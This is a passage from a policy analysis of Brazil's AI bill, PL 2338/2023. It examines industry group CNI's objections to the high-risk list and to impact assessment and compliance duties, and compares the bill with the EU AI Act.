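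This gives CNI some of what it wanted, including official lists of what is *not* high risk, but companies would have to wait for regulators to write those lists. It also helps some manufacturers more than others. A maker of medical devices has an obvious regulator in Anvisa, the health agency, while a furniture factory has no obvious equivalent and would probably depend on the central authority.

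Mecias de Jesus went further in Amendment 136, proposing that the sector authority define high risk through its own regulatory impact analysis. Gomes rejected this because his changes already gave those authorities a larger role. Article 16 requires an impact analysis and public participation before regulators detail the list or classify new uses. The main difference from the amendment is that Congress would still set the starting list.

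### Exhaustive or open?

CNI's requests for an exhaustive list and for sector detail are compatible. Congress would set the purposes in article 14, and sector authorities would decide which applications within them count as high risk. Article 16 already works this way. To make the list exhaustive, deputies would only need to remove the power that article 15 gives regulators to add new purposes.

CNI's reasons for the two requests are less consistent. Aires argued for sector regulation because a statute cannot keep up with technology that sometimes changes weekly. That is also an argument against a list that only Congress can extend. If each authority writes its own detailed rules, similar systems may also be treated differently across sectors, which Aires described as a problem for competition.

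An open list lets a regulator add uses that legislators missed. The commission of jurists behind the original bill finished its work on 7 December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to the Senado Federal's *Pauta da 17ª Reunião* (2024). The late 2024 draft also does not name credit scoring, a familiar use that the consumer group Idec (2024) asked to have counted as high risk. One could argue that credit is an essential private service, but an open list would let a regulator settle the matter without a new law. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) also wanted Gomes to restore part of the longer list in the 2023 bill.

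A regulator could reclassify a system after a company has already invested in it. Patricia Peck, a member of the national cybersecurity committee, raised this concern in July, noting that AI investments are expensive and take years to pay off. The late 2024 draft offers some protection by requiring regulators to provide a transition period for new uses and barring them from imposing abnormal or excessive burdens. The central authority must also notify the company and let it defend itself before reclassifying an individual system.

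The European Commission can also extend the EU's list by adding uses within the areas already listed, if they are at least as risky as the existing ones. Brazil could adopt a similar rule that lets regulators extend the list after consultation but applies high-risk duties to a use only once it appears on the published list. This would prevent the central authority from reclassifying a single system on grounds that no company could have looked up. It would give CNI most of the certainty it wants without requiring a new law for every new danger.

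Ribeiro has not released a substitute text, so the Chamber's position is not yet known. In March 2026, CGI.br, Brazil's internet steering committee, was still asking deputies to allow enough time between its release and the final vote.

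## Impact assessments and compliance duties

The bill requires a company with a high-risk system to study how the system could affect people's rights, keep records and run tests. CNI wants to reduce these duties. Its objections cover both the preliminary assessment, which sorts systems by risk, and the longer algorithmic impact assessment for high-risk systems.

### The preliminary assessment

According to Prado's account in the Senado Federal transcript, the July 2024 text required both developers and deployers to assess every AI system and keep the records. He expected AI to become a synonym for software, so companies would need a whole department to assess their everyday tools. For example, if a thousand firms bought the same spelling checker, they and its developer would have to produce 1,001 assessments. Prado pointed out that Brazil's data protection law already imposes duties on high-risk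 data processing without requiring companies to document an assessment before each operation.

Christina Aires, speaking for CNI, asked for a narrower rule. She said companies should assess only the cases where there is doubt and follow the list for the rest. This would work well with a clear list, but a vague one would leave many cases in doubt.

Senator Mecias de Jesus filed Amendment 135 on 8 July 2024 to delete the section containing the preliminary assessment. Gomes rejected the amendment because he considered the procedure important for sorting systems by risk. But he then made the assessment optional, and credited Amendment 146, which Senator Mara Gabrilli had filed on 4 November. Her amendment was mainly about health care. Gomes summarized it as proposing a quicker way to accept foreign authorities' analyses in the preliminary assessment, and did not mention making the assessment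 voluntary. Article 12 of the late 2024 draft makes the assessment voluntary but includes no procedure for foreign analyses.

According to the Senado Federal log, Gomes had not changed his position on either amendment by 5 December, when the committee approved the bill. His report does not cite CNI as a reason for the softer rule. The rule also goes further than Aires requested, since a company can skip the assessment even when it has serious doubts. It is hard to see why the procedure should be optional if it is too important to delete.

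The assessment is still compulsory in some cases. Article 29 requires it from developers of general-purpose and generative systems. Regulators can demand one from any company, and a company needs one to contest a high-risk label. Companies that do the assessment voluntarily may receive priority when an accredited body checks their compliance, and they can use the result as evidence that they comply with the law. The draft also keeps some provisions from the old rule, such as one that lets sector authorities waive the assessment, though most companies no longer have to do one.

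The Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) wants the assessment to be mandatory again. It argues that smaller companies could have a lighter version, and that the requirement would not affect innovation at all because the bill already exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. The claim about innovation is exaggerated, since paperwork at launch can still discourage a company from launching. But the coalition has a point about enforcement. High-risk duties apply even without an assessment, but a company that never checks may not know that it has them, and the regulator may not know either.

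The EU's AI Act offers a reasonable compromise. Under Article 6(4), a provider that believes its system is exempt despite falling within a listed high-risk use must document its reasons before selling the system. Brazil could require a short written assessment in the same situation. That would cover the doubtful cases Aires described but not the spelling checker.

### The algorithmic impact assessment

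Articles 25 to 28 of the late 2024 draft set out the longer assessment.

The duty falls on the developer or deployer that "introduces" a high-risk system or puts it into circulation on the market, taking into account its role in the supply chain. The draft defines putting a system on the market as first making it available to users. It is unclear whether that covers a factory that buys a system and gives it only to its own staff. A regulator would probably say that it does, because article 25 names deployers and a deployer is by definition a company that uses AI. The factory's lawyers could plausibly argue the opposite, so the Chamber should settle the question.

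In June 2024, Senator Mecias de Jesus, in *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)*, and Senator Laércio Oliveira (2024) proposed almost identical wording that would have moved the duty to carry out impact assessments up the supply chain, to "suppliers and/or developers". The similarity suggests a common source, but there is no evidence that it was CNI. The change would have helped factories that buy AI and burdened those that build it. It would also have produced worse assessments, because a developer can test a program but often doesn't know how a particular customer will use it. The senators' wording also applied the duty only when the preliminary assessment had classified the system as high risk. Once the preliminary assessment became optional, a company could have avoided the duty by skipping that assessment. The late 2024 draft keeps deployers in article 25 and applies the duty whenever the system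 or its use is high risk.

The company must complete the assessment before the system goes on the market. It must cover at least the risks and benefits to fundamental rights, the measures to reduce harm and how well those measures work. Regulators decide when the public must take part.

Developers must share their assessments with the central authority and the sector authorities. The article does not expressly require deployers to do the same, though article 16 gives sector authorities the job of receiving and analysing assessments in general.

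Under Article 26, the assessment continues throughout the system's life, with periodic updates and at least one whenever the system changes significantly. This rule remains in the text before the Chamber. If a company learns of an unexpected and relevant risk to people's rights, it must immediately tell the authorities, the other companies in the chain and, where necessary, the people affected.

CNI's complaint about overlapping regulators is fair here. Article 25 requires both the central authority and the sector authorities to set how often companies update their assessments. Both can also simplify the assessment. A manufacturer could end up with two timetables unless the authorities agree on one.

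Article 28 makes the conclusions public, except for trade secrets. Prado objected that they might reveal weaknesses attackers could exploit, and that the benefit of publishing them did not justify the risk. The exception does not clearly cover such weaknesses, because a security flaw is not necessarily a trade secret. But job applicants have a legitimate interest in knowing whether an employer has checked its software for bias. The Chamber could let companies withhold security details while still publishing their findings on discrimination.

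In August 2025, CNI asked the Chamber to cut back this assessment. The slides, *Considerações competitividade e ecossistema*, propose to "reduce requirements such as algorithmic impact assessment" but contain no replacement wording for any article. They do not specify whether CNI wants fewer companies to do the assessment, less content or fewer updates. The difference matters because fewer updates might reduce protection only slightly if the system has not changed, while exempting all deployers would exclude from the assessment the companies that know how the system is used.

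### Is the Brazilian bill stricter than EU law?

Prado told the senators that parts of the bill were stricter than the European rules, and Aires said she had heard the same. This is largely true of the impact assessment requirements.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from fewer organisations than the Brazilian draft does. Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, must do one when they use most kinds of listed high-risk AI. The requirement also covers any company that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. An ordinary manufacturer that uses AI to choose job applicants does not have to do this assessment, though it probably would under the Brazilian draft.

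The EU AI Act prescribes the assessment's content in more detail. The organisation must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, how humans will oversee the system, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It must complete the assessment before first use, update it when the facts change, and send the results to a regulator. The Act requires a published summary of the findings only from public bodies, through the EU database of high-risk systems, while the Brazilian bill would also make private companies' conclusions public.

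EU law is stricter in other respects. A provider of a high-risk system must have a quality management system, put the product through a conformity assessment before sale and keep its technical documentation for ten years. The Brazilian draft lets regulators accredit outside bodies to check compliance, but does not generally require such a check before sale. Companies that develop high-risk AI therefore have more duties in Europe, while private companies that only use it would often face a heavier assessment in Brazil. Most manufacturers are probably users rather than developers, so the comparison supports CNI's complaint.

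Europe has little experience with these assessments so far, so it is too early to know whether they prevent much harm. The EU AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 27, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for listed high-risk uses until December 2027 at the latest.

### Records, testing and bias

Article 18 of the late 2024 draft adds other duties for high-risk systems and divides them between the company that builds the system and the one that uses it.

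| Duty | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Record the governance measures taken during development, so that the deployer can get the information it needs | Document the relevant stages of the system's life and the degree of human supervision |
| Monitoring | Log the system's operation to check accuracy and robustness | Check results for accuracy, robustness and unlawful discrimination |
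| Testing | Test for safety | Document tests of reliability and safety |
| Bias | Reduce and prevent bias when the risk comes from applying the system | The same |
| Information | Help others interpret the results, and be open about management policies | Help others interpret the results |

The bias clause is the same for developers and deployers, which is a mistake. It covers discrimination that comes from applying the system, which makes sense for a deployer. But a developer's most important contribution is often the training data, and the clause does not clearly cover bias already in the data. The Chamber should extend the clause to cover it, since a factory that buys the system usually cannot inspect the data.

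The draft softens these duties by requiring only "reasonable efforts" in line with the state of the art and by making each company responsible only for its own phase of the system's life. It also lets sector authorities relax or waive duties according to a company's position in the supply chain. However, companies must adopt the listed measures "among others", so they cannot be sure that completing the list is enough.

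Gomes had already removed the requirement for an *encarregado*, a designated person in charge, which appeared in earlier versions and which businesses disliked. He accepted amendments from three senators to delete the concept so that companies could organise their own governance. According to Brasil de Fato, he later also deleted article 31, which required developers of generative AI to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before selling their systems.

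### A manufacturer that buys a hiring tool

A furniture maker that buys a program to rank job applicants can skip the preliminary assessment because the program is almost certainly high risk.

As a deployer, the company should do an algorithmic impact assessment before using the program, at least on the more likely reading of article 25. It can ask the supplier for the necessary information, though the supplier may withhold trade secrets. If the company also needs a data protection impact report, it can do the two together under article 27 of the draft. This is useful because both would cover many of the same topics, such as what data the program uses and what could go wrong for applicants.

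The company would then keep records of testing and of how much its recruiters rely on the program's ranking. Applicants could ask for an explanation, which the company would have to provide free of charge and in plain language. They could also contest the result and request human review. Recruiters would need enough time and training to disagree with the ranking.

If the company finds after six months that the program ranks women lower than equally qualified men, and this is a new and relevant risk, it must immediately report the problem to the authorities and the supplier. It may also have to inform the applicants. The report would probably go to ANPD because the furniture industry has no regulator of its own.

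The company could also become a developer under Article 18, even if it wrote none of the code. If it starts using the program to choose which employees to dismiss, it has arguably changed the program's purpose and would take on a developer's duties, such as logging the program's operation. This is harsh on a small company, but the supplier tested the program for hiring, and someone needs to test it for dismissals.

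In Europe, the same company would not have to do the Article 27 assessment, but it would have to assign trained people to oversee the program, keep the program's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it was using the program. If it used AI on existing employees, it would have to tell them and their representatives beforehand.

### CNI's alternatives

CNI wants each company's duties to match its role. The late 2024 draft largely does this by dividing duties in article 18 and requiring companies to give one another the information and technical help they need. CNI still asks for this in its 2025 slides, but does not explain what is wrong with the existing division.

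Relief for small firms is more limited. The draft lets the central authority simplify impact assessments for certain types of company and requires it to consider company size when it sets procedures for explanations. CGI.br also points to article 67 of the text before the Chamber, which requires authorities to set different criteria for AI systems *offered* by micro-enterprises, small companies and start-ups that develop the national technology industry. That article could help a start-up that sells a hiring tool but not a small furniture maker that buys it. CNI represents both kinds of company, and small buyers have the better case for relief because they have less control over the technology. Relief should consist of templates and simpler procedures rather than an exemption, since a biased program harms an applicant just as much when the employer is small.

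The draft's simplified regimes could help some larger companies too. They exclude high-risk systems only in the category for open standards and formats. A high-risk project could therefore receive lighter duties because it serves industrial policy, even though that purpose does not make it less dangerous. Article 73 of the Chamber text keeps simplified regimes for research in production and public-interest projects, among other cases. Deputies could simplify only the duties that do not protect people directly, for example by allowing shorter reports but still requiring bias tests.

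The bill gives no specific exemption from the duties in article 18 to off-the-shelf software or to AI inside regulated products. The case for relief is stronger for AI inside regulated products. If a regulator already checks a machine's safety, it makes sense for the maker to put the AI tests in the same file. But the existing check may cover only physical safety, not discrimination or privacy, so the relief should apply only to risks that the other rules address. Off-the-shelf software is a poor category for relief because the term describes how a company buys a program rather than what the program does, and it may well include the furniture maker's hiring tool.

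CNI also wants what Aires called *autorregulação regulada*, or self-regulation under a public regulator's supervision. She argued that companies and regulators could then adjust the rules together, case by case. The late 2024 draft provides for much of this. Companies can write codes of practice, alone or through associations, and sector authorities approve them. Companies can also form a non-profit body that sets technical standards, works out how the law's governance structures apply in a particular context and receives information about risks. Regulators must consider membership of a code when they decide on penalties, but following a code does not replace compliance with the law.

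This limit seems sensible. An industry association often knows more than a regulator about how a factory uses its machines, but it also has an interest in keeping compliance costs low. Article 41 does not require a self-regulatory body to include workers, consumers or anyone else affected by its members' systems. If the Chamber gives these bodies more power, it should also give those people a say.

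Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a civil society research organisation, has also published proposals to improve the bill's legal drafting, with separate chapters on impact assessments and on good practice and governance. The Chamber does not appear to have released new wording on these duties.

### What compliance would cost

CNI warns in its slides of higher costs, lost investment and an outdated industry, but it has not estimated the cost of compliance, either for a single impact assessment or for a typical factory. Prado called the cost of assessing all software "gigantic", also without giving a figure. However, the late 2024 draft limits most of the duties to high-risk uses.

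The cost of complying with the bill depends heavily on how many AI systems count as high risk. ITS Rio, the institute that Ronaldo Lemos directs, examined 110 Brazilian AI initiatives and found that 35% could be high risk under PL 2338/2023. The European study that inspired it had found 18% under the EU's rules. This is some evidence that Brazil's rules would reach further, but part of the gap may come from the different initiatives each study examined. Gomes also changed the high-risk rules several times during 2024, so the 35% may not apply to every version of the bill. Neither percentage measures cost, which also depends on how long an assessment takes and how often a company must repeat it.

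The industry federation of Minas Gerais, FIEMG (2025), studied the Senate-approved text and noted that the lack of specific AI rules already creates legal uncertainty for companies. It wants clear regulation that encourages innovation without sacrificing safety or fundamental rights.

CNI is well placed to produce the missing figures because many of its members already handle personal data, and some will have written data protection impact reports. It could ask those members how many hours the reports took, then have a few factories try the algorithmic assessment on a real hiring tool. If most of the work overlapped with the data protection report, the case for cutting the assessment would be weak. If a small factory needed weeks of extra legal advice, CNI would have much better evidence for a simplified version than it has offered so far.
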